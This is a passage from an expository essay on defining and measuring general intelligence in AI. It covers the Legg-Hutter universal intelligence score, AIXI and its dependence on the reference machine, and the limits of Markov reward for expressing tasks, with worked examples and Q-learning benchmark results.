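Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI as Normal Technology, think that a better definition of AGI wouldn't make it a useful milestone. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects on the war. They argue that AGI has no such obvious threshold, and that crossing whatever line someone draws wouldn't have immediate consequences. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

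Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine a much more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that could search the web and use tools. This system could beat any human at chess by downloading a chess engine. It might do enough other tasks well to meet some definitions of AGI, but it couldn't acquire new skills from experience without further training, and it would probably fail badly at many real jobs. Even a more capable system would affect the economy slowly, because companies have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work. This took decades with electricity and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we can identify AGI only once we know what effects a system has had.

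This is a good reason not to plan around a date for "AGI" without knowing what the term refers to. A government preparing for mass unemployment has little use for a forecast that depends on a robot building a toy Ferrari. People can instead forecast a specific capability and decide beforehand what to do when AI reaches it. For example, a company might require stronger security before using any system that can carry out AI research by itself. It can do that without knowing how the system will eventually affect the economy.

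Capabilities that are both important and easy to observe are hard to find. Anyone can check an exam score, but an AI passing the SAT changes very little. The automated coder would be much more important, but its test is whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI, a hypothetical question that outsiders might not be able to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of this difficulty by letting its panel decide, but the date then depends on the panelists' opinions.

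The argument about slow adoption also seems weaker for AI research than for the rest of the economy. AI companies can use the systems they build immediately, without waiting for other industries to reorganise. If AI greatly accelerated their research, AI capabilities could change quickly while most offices worked much as before.

There is some evidence against a rapid acceleration. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published by Naam in November 2026, compared forecasts based on METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam found that the systems handled much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts implied. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's results would predict. Four months is a short period, and Naam made little use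 of data from Anthropic, which had published less detail. But measurements of real work are a better guide to when AI might automate research than scores on tidy tasks that a program can mark.

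## A formal measure that joins breadth and level

Almost every definition so far compares machines with people, whether the median adult, the 90th-percentile professional or tens of thousands of experts. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that doesn't mention people. An IQ score ranks someone within a population. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) argued that ranking machines this way would work badly, because some might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population would change with every new technology.

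Legg and Hutter reviewed how psychologists and other experts had defined intelligence, and condensed those definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The ability to achieve goals is level, and the wide range of environments is breadth. The Legg-Hutter score expresses this definition as a formula.

### Agents, environments and rewards

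An *agent*, written $\pi$, is any rule that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An *environment*, written $\mu$, takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best agent always guesses one. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up 64% of the time, and an agent that keeps count will eventually switch to guessing two.

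This is the reinforcement learning setup from the maze. Legg and Hutter adopted it because they needed a way to give any agent a goal. Building in a goal would limit each agent to that goal, and explaining it in words would exclude agents without language. Animal trainers solve the same problem with food. In this setup, the agent always tries to get more reward, but the environment determines what earns it. To Legg and Hutter, any game, problem or test seems to fit this framework. Their view is close to the reward hypothesis, which is that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal.

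The *value* $V(\pi, \mu)$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter don't discount later rewards, because a discount factor limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the limit is about 20 steps, and whatever the factor, some tasks require planning further ahead. Instead, they admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The coin game would qualify if a correct guess earned a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on.

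Reward counts from the agent's first action, so an agent that needs a million tosses to notice a biased coin loses reward while it learns. In this respect the value measures adaptability, much like Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency. Unlike Chollet's formula, it subtracts nothing for knowledge the agent started with. An impossibly large table of precomputed answers could therefore get a very high score. Legg and Hutter say they would accept this, since they care only about how well an agent performs.

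### Simpler environments count for more

The score covers every environment that is *computable*, meaning that a program could calculate its probabilities. This includes random environments, because a program can calculate the chance that a coin lands heads without predicting the toss. Legg and Hutter exclude incomputable environments partly because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in one. They also point out that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense.

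Infinitely many environments qualify, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, and its next value is 58. An intelligence test that marks 10 as correct therefore rewards the use of Occam's razor.

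To measure simplicity, they use *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, which they call the *reference machine*. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits themselves. For an environment, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies it, and each extra bit halves its weight. The full score is

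$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

Here $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the agent's score, and the sum runs over $E$, the set of all computable environments that meet the limit on rewards. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024.

### A generalist and two specialists

Suppose only three environments exist: a lever that pays out when the agent pulls it, a maze, and chess. Their shortest programs are one, two and three bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (A real program for chess would be far longer.)

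| Agent | Lever (1/2) | Maze (1/4) | Chess (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Chess specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Lever specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The generalist scores well above the chess specialist, which is the kind of result Legg and Hutter wanted. They note that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They expect Deep Blue to score below even a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

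But the lever specialist, which can only pull a lever, beats the generalist because of how the environments are weighted. If the same total weight were split equally among the three environments, each specialist would score about 0.29 and the generalist 0.35. A high score is therefore proof of breadth only if the weight is spread over many environments.

Breadth and level can also substitute for each other because the score is a weighted average, so strength in one place can make up for weakness in another, as in the five-task example. The generalist could match the lever specialist by raising its value in every environment from 0.4 to about 0.57. An agent with a score of 0.5 could therefore be mediocre at everything or perfect at one thing.

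The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which isn't the same as its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment, with intricate relationships between actions and observations, in which the agent always gets the maximum reward, even if it does nothing.

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had already devised. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and initially gives each a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the observation well gain weight and any that ruled it out are eliminated. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over the remaining hypotheses and assuming that it will continue to choose well.

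Suppose two hypotheses remain, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. According to both, a red button pays 0.5 points per press. A blue button pays nothing according to the more probable hypothesis and 1 point according to the other. If AIXI has only one press left, it presses red, because blue is worth only 1/3 of a point on average. If it has ten presses left, pressing red every time gives 5 points. Trying blue once and then using the better button gives

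$$\tfrac{2}{3}(9 \times 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(10 \times 1) \approx 6.3$$

so AIXI tries blue. Unlike the maze agent, it needs no separate rule telling it to explore. It explores when the information seems worth the cost.

Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent can expect a higher reward on average over all computable environments, using the weights above. It doesn't get the highest reward in every environment, and an agent designed for a particular one can do better there. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because Google's system starts out knowing a lot about roads.

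Optimal choices can also turn out badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, and a player who says yes gets the note. Any intelligent player will be saying yes by the thirteenth note, not knowing that the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

### The far end of the scale

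Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, call AIXI "Universal AI" and place it at the end of a continuum, after the regions for AGI and superintelligence. Nothing can lie beyond it, because by definition no agent has a higher score. The report doesn't need an exact boundary between AGI and superintelligence, only a large difference in score.

Including an endpoint that nobody can build gives researchers a second way to study superintelligence. They can extrapolate upwards from current systems, but a superintelligence might be very different from those. They can also work downwards from what mathematicians have proved about the endpoint. For example, AIXI's method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments, which sets an upper limit on how efficiently any system can learn from data.

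Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, which would be hard to do. They define AGI and superintelligence by tasks that interest people, but we don't know how people would score. Legg and Hutter think a human would do well in extremely simple environments. Beyond that they are unsure, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. They suggest that some machine-learning algorithms might not score much lower than people. If so, a program could score higher than humans and still be unable to do anyone's job.

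### A score nobody can calculate

No program can work out $K(\mu)$ for every environment, so nobody can calculate the exact score or run AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm. A program can approximate AIXI's choices more closely the longer it runs, but there is no general way to tell how close it is.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Randomness has a useful mathematical definition even though nobody can check a sequence of digits for every possible pattern, and statisticians test for it by looking for many patterns. Similarly, a tester could generate random programs that describe environments, try an agent in each, and weight each result by the length of its program. To make the weights computable, the tester could replace $K$ with a measure that also counts how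 long a program takes to run.

An earlier test, the C-Test, did something like this for letter sequences. In one of its easier questions, people have to give the next letter in a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Its results for human subjects were reasonable, but it only tests whether people can predict sequences, not whether they can act in an environment that responds. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate the full score, and acknowledged that building a practical test from it isn't straightforward.

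Although AIXI is incomputable, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an ordinary program can get as close to its score as we like. The program only has to store a table of what AIXI would do in the first $k$ steps, for a large enough $k$. They discount later rewards, so what happens after that hardly matters. But the table would be enormous, and nobody has a practical way to fill it in. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady improvements in intelligence.

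### Comparing AIXI with a language model

The maze program's averaging method and the finished table it produced are both agents in the Legg-Hutter sense, because each determines the next action from what has happened so far. We could score either with the formula, but only the averaging method would get credit for learning new mazes.

AIXI also learns from scratch, so Genewein and colleagues compare it with a language model's architecture and training method rather than with the finished model. Their test would add up reward over the system's whole lifetime, including the time when it is still learning and making mistakes.

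A trained model might beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, even if AIXI first received all of the model's training data. A large neural network is more specialised than AIXI, and a specialised method can suit a limited set of tests better. AIXI is guaranteed to do better only eventually, as the tests broaden towards the full range of computable tasks. A trained model's benchmark results are therefore a poor measure of how far its training method is from AIXI.

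AIXI may still help show which parts a general learner needs. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a universal predictor plus planning. They think pretraining on a huge amount of text can be seen as a limited approximation of the predictor, which would leave planning and decision-making to be added. They say it is an open question how well reinforcement learning and the software around a model provide these.

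### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Any universal computer can imitate any other if it first runs an interpreter, so changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits. For this reason, Legg and Hutter describe $K$ as nearly independent of the machine. But a fixed number of bits can still change the weights greatly, since ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. In the toy example, a machine on which chess has the one-bit program and the lever has the three-bit program would swap the specialists' scores, giving the chess specialist 0.5 and the lever specialist 0.125.

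The choice of reference machine doesn't matter much for pure prediction in the long run. A bad choice causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it observes the next symbol whatever it predicted. But an agent that acts observes only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter use this difference to construct reference machines on which AIXI behaves terribly.

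One construction starts with any computable policy, such as "never press a button", and defines an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has such a short program that AIXI starts out about 99% sure it is in that environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, AIXI then expects less than 0.01 from pressing a button, so it won't press one as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Since the environment looks exactly like a normal one to an agent that obeys, AIXI never gets any evidence against it.

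Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior". AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on another. For any program, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

They also undermine another claim in AIXI's favour, that it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is Pareto optimal when the class includes all computable environments. For any supposedly better rival, there is an environment that gives the original agent reward forever from the point where the two first act differently, and gives the rival none.

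Legg and Hutter expected that, for highly intelligent agents, switching between simple reference machines would make only a minor difference. One could object that nobody would choose a machine as strange as the dogmatic one just described, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to require that it can imitate a standard machine with a short interpreter, but the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to do so. Also requiring a short interpreter in the other direction would exclude complicated dogmas, but perhaps not "do nothing". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that either requirement just moves the problem to the choice of standard machine.

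Another remedy is to make the agent explore more, as an agent called BayesExp does. BayesExp eventually approaches the best possible average performance whatever the reference machine, but to do so it has to try actions that, by its own estimates, are probably extremely harmful or dangerous. This remedy also changes only the agent, so the score still depends on the reference machine.

Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible, which should help with simple dogmas. For example, a record of someone pressing the button and still earning rewards afterwards would rule out the trap.

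Like the choice of reference machine, the choice of how to formalise reinforcement learning is arbitrary. Versions differ, for example, in whether agents and environments can behave randomly or must be deterministic. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) asked whether agents would keep the same ranking when converted from one version to another. One type of conversion would guarantee this, but they found that it doesn't exist between certain deterministic and random versions. They compared agents by having each environment vote for the one that earns more reward, because they found the Legg-Hutter score too unwieldy for such proofs. Their work therefore suggests a similar problem for the score but doesn't establish one.

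### Whether all computable tasks matter

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for giving simple environments more weight. The justification does have a gap, because Occam's razor is a rule for choosing which explanation to believe when several fit the evidence, and it doesn't follow that doing well in simple environments is more important. Legg and Hutter connect the two by arguing that agents should, on average, benefit from using the razor correctly. That is a good reason if intelligence is mostly about finding patterns, but someone who wants to know whether a system can run a hospital has little reason to give most of the weight to environments with very short programs.

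A related objection is that most computable tasks are of no interest to anyone. Genewein and colleagues answer that we could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. Excluding the rest would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also mention giving those tasks less weight instead. Either way, someone has to judge what people will care about, as Majumdar's definition of generality also requires. The Legg-Hutter score appears not to need that judgement, but the choice of reference machine has much the same effect.

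In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) doubts that any single number could capture intelligence in general. He considers skill at achieving goals just one aspect of it, which we can measure alongside others such as growth and joy. Legg and Hutter would count these other aspects only where they affect performance. Their approach seems reasonable for the narrower purpose of comparing what systems can do, though a single number still hides any unevenness in a system's abilities.

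The no-free-lunch theorems, which Goldfeder and colleagues use against the idea of general intelligence, are a weaker objection to the score. Suppose an agent has seen the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the next one. If 0000 and 0001 are equally likely, no method of prediction does better than a coin toss. The same is true after any number of zeros, as long as every sequence is equally likely. Legg and Hutter reply that their score gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can generate, rather than treating all environments as equally likely. After a thousand zeros, the sequence that continues with another zero usually has a shorter program than the one that continues with a one, so predicting zero does better on average.

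*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a version of this for classification, where a program learns to sort examples into categories. Some methods are better than others when the weights are based on Occam's razor. The paper leaves open the more complicated case of optimisation, in which a program's actions affect what it sees next. Legg and Hutter also concede that some other theorem might limit the scores of agents that computers can run, although they knew of none.

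A method that relies on Occam's razor will do well in practice only if simple patterns are common in the world. The success of science is some evidence that they are.

### More than one AIXI

AIXI considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so it can't represent a world that contains another AIXI, or one in which its own thinking is part of what happens. If two AIXIs played a game against each other, each would be part of the other's environment, and neither would consider the correct hypothesis. Researchers call this the *grain-of-truth problem*, because a Bayesian agent's guarantees normally require it to start by giving the truth a probability above zero.

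One objection to AIXI is that it can't consider agents like itself. This matters for a theory of superintelligence because powerful systems would probably have to deal with each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they are predicting. It answers the objection by proving that there is a universal predictor whose hypotheses can include programs that use the predictor itself. Agents built on this predictor can predict one another consistently, including what each expects the other to predict. Genewein and colleagues cite this work as a solution to the problem, but they say that practical algorithms based on AIXI remain elusive.

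## The argument that reinforcement learning is the most general task

Legg and Hutter built their score on reinforcement learning because any game, problem or test seemed to fit that framework. If they are right, it can look as though a program that does reinforcement learning is already general. The argument goes like this:

1. We can pose any task as maximising reward.
2. A reinforcement learner maximises reward in whatever environment we give it.
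3. So a reinforcement learner is a system for any task, and in that sense an AGI.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is the main source for the claim that it is the most general task. In his 2004 reward hypothesis, he proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing expected total reward. The hypothesis is about how to state goals, and it doesn't imply that any program can achieve them.

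*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) combines Sutton's hypothesis with a definition from John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If all goals are reward maximisation and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Nobody has solved that problem yet. Norvig and Stuart Russell similarly suggest in their standard AI textbook that one might consider reinforcement learning to encompass all of AI, a remark about how much the problem includes.

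David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, came closest to the full conclusion. According to Lambert and Gilbert in *Three seasons of RL*, he showed a slide at a 2016 conference that read "DL + RL = AGI". "DL" is deep learning, the training of large neural networks, so even there Silver wasn't claiming that reinforcement learning was enough by itself. He presumably meant the slide as a research programme, not a description of the programs of 2016. His later hypothesis that "reward is enough" is about whether maximising reward would produce intelligence, not whether every task fits the reinforcement learning format.

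None of these researchers claims that every reinforcement learning program is already an AGI. That conclusion only seems to follow from what they do claim.

### A task that reward can't express

Suppose a robot waiter serves two tables in turn, over and over, and can bring either soup or salad. The owner wants the two tables to get different dishes and doesn't mind which table gets which. The robot's policy is one fixed choice for each table, so there are four possible policies, two of which are acceptable.

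Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that the usual kind of reward can't express a task with this structure. The usual kind is a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current situation and action, and not on anything that happened earlier. For the waiter, the designer has to pick four numbers, one for each dish at each table. Here is one attempt, with 3 points for soup and 1 for salad at the first table, and 0 for soup and 2 for salad at the second:

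| First table | Second table | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Salad | Yes | 5 |
| Salad | Soup | Yes | 1 |
| Soup | Soup | No | 3 |
| Salad | Salad | No | 3 |

One acceptable policy beats both unacceptable ones, but the other loses to them. No other choice of numbers would do better. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards at the two tables, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the total weight that discounting gives to all the visits to each table. The value of serving dish $a$ at the first table and dish $b$ at the second is

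$$V(a,b) = w_1 r_1(a) + w_2 r_2(b)$$

If we add up the values of the two acceptable policies, each of the four rewards appears exactly once. The same is true of the two unacceptable policies, so

$$V(\text{soup},\text{salad}) + V(\text{salad},\text{soup}) = V(\text{soup},\text{soup}) + V(\text{salad},\text{salad})$$

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger, but no choice of rewards and discount factor makes it larger.

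The right dish at one table depends on what the robot does at the other, but a Markov reward has to score each dish separately. Abel and colleagues give another example, in which an agent on a grid may choose any of the four directions but has to keep moving in the one it chose. They also consider richer kinds of task, in which the designer ranks all the policies or ranks particular sequences of events. Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

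These cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward could single out each set. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the policies within a set became less alike.

The paper also gives an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports failure if none does. But even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be in may therefore be unable to specify the task in advance.

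### Letting the reward depend on the past

The waiter's task becomes easy to specify if the reward can depend on the previous dish. The restaurant can give the robot one point whenever it serves something different from last time. Only the two acceptable policies earn that point every time.

Abel and colleagues left out rewards of this kind partly because they are hard to learn from. The number of possible histories grows exponentially and could exceed a million after 20 dishes. But here the robot needs to remember only the last dish it served. If its observation includes that dish, the reward again depends only on the current situation and action, so an ordinary Markov reward works. Bowling and colleagues note that a follow-up paper by Abel's group resolves the counterexample in much this way. The example therefore proves that a reward can fail when the description of the situation omits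 something relevant, but not that reinforcement learning can't pose the task.

There is a general recipe for rewards that depend on the past. Suppose a person's preferences are consistent enough that we can give every possible history $h$ a utility $u(h)$. When a new step $t$ happens, the reward is the change in utility:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history with the new step added. If the utility goes from 0 to 2 to 1 to 5, the rewards are 2, −1 and 4. They add up to 5, the utility of the whole history, so an agent that maximises total reward also maximises utility. Bowling and colleagues point out that calculating this reward may require remembering everything that has happened, which could be too much for any real agent or designer.

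Some goals involving risk also need memory. In one of their examples, an agent first gets 0 or 1 at random and then chooses either 0 or 1. Suppose we score policies by their average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first payout always gives a total of 1 with no variance, for a score of 1. The best choice depends on the first payout, and an agent that remembers it can learn this policy from an ordinary reward.

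### Five conditions on goals

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles over those histories. They show that a simple Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and the fifth is new.

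| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, prefer one or be indifferent | Justice and happiness, if nobody can rank them |
| Transitivity | Never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A | Any circular preference |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options doesn't change which is better | A limit on average emissions |
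| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety first, however small the risk |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories can weaken a preference between them but not reverse it | Different dishes for the two tables |

The last axiom is the one that rules out the waiter's task. In terms of utility, it requires

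$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two possible continuations, $t$ is a step that comes before either one, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. Let $A$ be salad at the second table and $B$ be soup there. If $t$ is soup at the first table, the left side has to be positive. If $t$ is salad, it has to be negative. But the bracket is the same in both cases, and $\gamma(t)$ can't be negative, so the equation must fail for at least one of them.

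Limits on averages break independence in a less obvious way. Suppose a factory owner wants to maximise profit while keeping average emissions at or below 10 tonnes a day. Each day, Plan A makes a profit of 5 and emits 10 tonnes, while Plan B makes 8 and emits 14. The owner prefers Plan A because Plan B breaks the limit. Now suppose the owner tosses a coin each morning and closes the factory for the day if it lands heads. Plan A now averages a profit of 2.5, and Plan B averages a profit of 4 with 7 tonnes of emissions. Both plans meet the limit, so the owner now prefers Plan B. An agent that maximises expected reward could never reverse its preference like this.

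*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological goals are often minimums that an organism has to meet rather than quantities to maximise. If so, no single reward could represent them.

Some philosophers dispute completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives the example of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which may have no common measure. Anyone who writes a reward function must still decide how much each is worth relative to the other. The paper recommends continuing to use rewards while knowing which goals they exclude.

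Rewards are also only one way to write down a goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare them to expressions in a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the goal unchanged, because rewards only express a ranking of behaviours. Goals can also be written as logical conditions, as in classical planning programs, or as instructions to keep a total within a certain range. Markov rewards are popular largely because existing planning and learning algorithms can use them efficiently.

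### One number or several

The computer scientist Peter Vamplew and his colleagues think it is a mistake to use a single number as the reward, because most real decisions involve several objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), they would instead give the agent a separate reward for each objective and a rule for trading them off.

One of their arguments concerns weighted averages, the usual way to combine objectives. Suppose a robot taxi can drive in three ways, which we score for punctuality and comfort:

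| Driving style | Punctuality | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

Most passengers would probably want the balanced style, but no weighted average of the two scores would rank it first, because either the fast or the gentle style always gets at least 5. This is a good argument against weighted averages, but not against using a single number as the reward. The designer could make the reward equal to the smaller of the two scores and give it at the end of the trip. The balanced style would then get 4 and the others would get 0.

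Absolute priorities are harder to reduce to one number. For example, a rule might forbid a taxi from accepting any extra risk of injury, however small, to save any amount of time. No finite penalty for injuries reproduces that rule exactly, because if the risk is small enough, the time saved outweighs the penalty. But it isn't clear that anyone has this goal. A taxi that followed the rule would never drive, since every trip adds some risk, and a large penalty may be closer to what people want.

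The best argument from Vamplew and colleagues may be that a single reward makes it harder for a system to generalise to new tasks. Suppose a delivery robot gets one reward that combines speed and electricity use, and the price of electricity then doubles. If the robot has only seen totals such as −7, it can't tell how much of each came from electricity, so it has to learn again from new experience. A robot that kept separate records of speed and electricity use could work out its new preferences immediately. This kind of adaptability is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

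They also say that a single reward is a special case of multiple rewards, so a method for several rewards is more general. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) supports this mathematically by proving that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of fixed policies. For the waiter, one reward could count soups and another salads, and the acceptable policies are those that score at least one of each per round.

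These objections only slightly weaken the argument that a reinforcement learner is an AGI. A designer who can tell success from failure can give a reward of 1 at the end for success and 0 for failure. This works for the waiter and taxi examples and for most of what employers ask people to do. Where it doesn't work, as with values that nobody can rank, it is often unclear what doing the task well would mean.

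Writing down a good reward can be very hard in practice. Abel and colleagues quote a complaint about the difficulty of putting a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A reward that arrives only at the end may also give the learner no useful feedback. For example, a program that starts by typing random letters could in principle get a reward of 1 for winning a literary prize, but it will never win one, so it will never learn from the reward.

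### A learner for any finite problem

The claim that a reinforcement learner maximises reward in any environment is true of some algorithms, in a sense. *Q-learning* is one of the best known. Like the averaging method from the maze, it keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. But it doesn't wait until the end of a run to update the table. After every step it adjusts one entry, using its own estimate of what will happen next:

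$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward it just got, $s'$ is the new situation, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the step size, which controls how far the entry moves. The "max" term is the highest value the current table gives to any action in the new situation.

In the maze, every move gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. Suppose all the entries start at 0 and the step size is 1/2. The first time the program goes north from the Corridor and escapes, that entry moves to −0.5. The second time it moves to −0.75, then to −0.875, approaching the true value of −1. Meanwhile, the entry for going east from the Fork approaches −2, which is the reward for that move plus the best value from the Corridor. Correct values spread backwards from the exit in this way until the whole table is right.

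In 1992 Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that Q-learning converges on the correct value of each action in any finite Markov decision process, provided the program keeps trying every action in every situation, the rewards are bounded, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Under these conditions the same algorithm will find the best policy for a maze, a card game, a lift controller or Go, so if that is enough to make a system general, general systems have existed since the 1990s.

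But Go has more than $10^{170}$ legal positions. A computer that had updated a billion entries every second since the Big Bang would have made about $4 \times 10^{26}$ updates and visited almost none of the table. The proof requires it to visit every entry repeatedly. The table also treats all positions as unrelated. A player who learns that a group of stones is in danger can apply this to a position that differs only in where one irrelevant stone sits on the far side of the board, but tabular Q-learning has to learn it again from nothing.

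Programs that play Go well replace the table with a neural network, which gives similar positions similar values. That makes learning feasible, but the proof of convergence no longer applies, so whether the algorithm works depends much more on the problem.

### Three algorithms and two simple tests

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the problem matters, using tests that each isolate one ability. In its memory test, the agent sees a single signal, +1 or −1, at the start, waits a number of steps, and has to repeat the signal at the end.

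The exploration test is a square grid called "deep sea". The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row at each step, moving either left or right. Each move right carries a tiny penalty, but the agent gets a large reward at the end only if it moves right at every step. The actions for moving left and right also vary from square to square, so the agent can't succeed by repeating the same action.

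An agent that moves at random on a grid with 50 rows has a $2^{-50}$ chance of finding the reward in each attempt, so it would need about $10^{15}$ attempts on average. At a million attempts per second, this would take about 36 years.

The researchers tried three algorithms on both tests, with 10,000 attempts at each size. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, and Bootstrapped DQN is a version designed to explore better. A2C is a different type of algorithm, which they ran with a network that has some memory.

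| Algorithm | Memory | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Fails if it has to wait more than one step | Poor |
| Bootstrapped DQN | Fails if it has to wait more than one step | Good, up to the largest grid tested |
| A2C | Good up to 30 steps, then no better than chance | Poor |

All three algorithms are reinforcement learners, and both tests are reinforcement learning problems. None of the algorithms did well on both tests, although a person who understood the rules could pass either one immediately. These are old algorithms, and combining their better features might produce one that passes both tests. But the results show that a reinforcement learner can lack even very simple abilities.

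Osband and colleagues say that, by some definitions, an agent that can learn a wide variety of tasks at or above human level is an AGI. They describe agents that learn many important tasks as the great *promise* of reinforcement learning. One algorithm had mastered Go by playing against itself, but they had no clear idea whether it would be any good at driving a car or managing a power plant.

### Accepting a task and being able to do it

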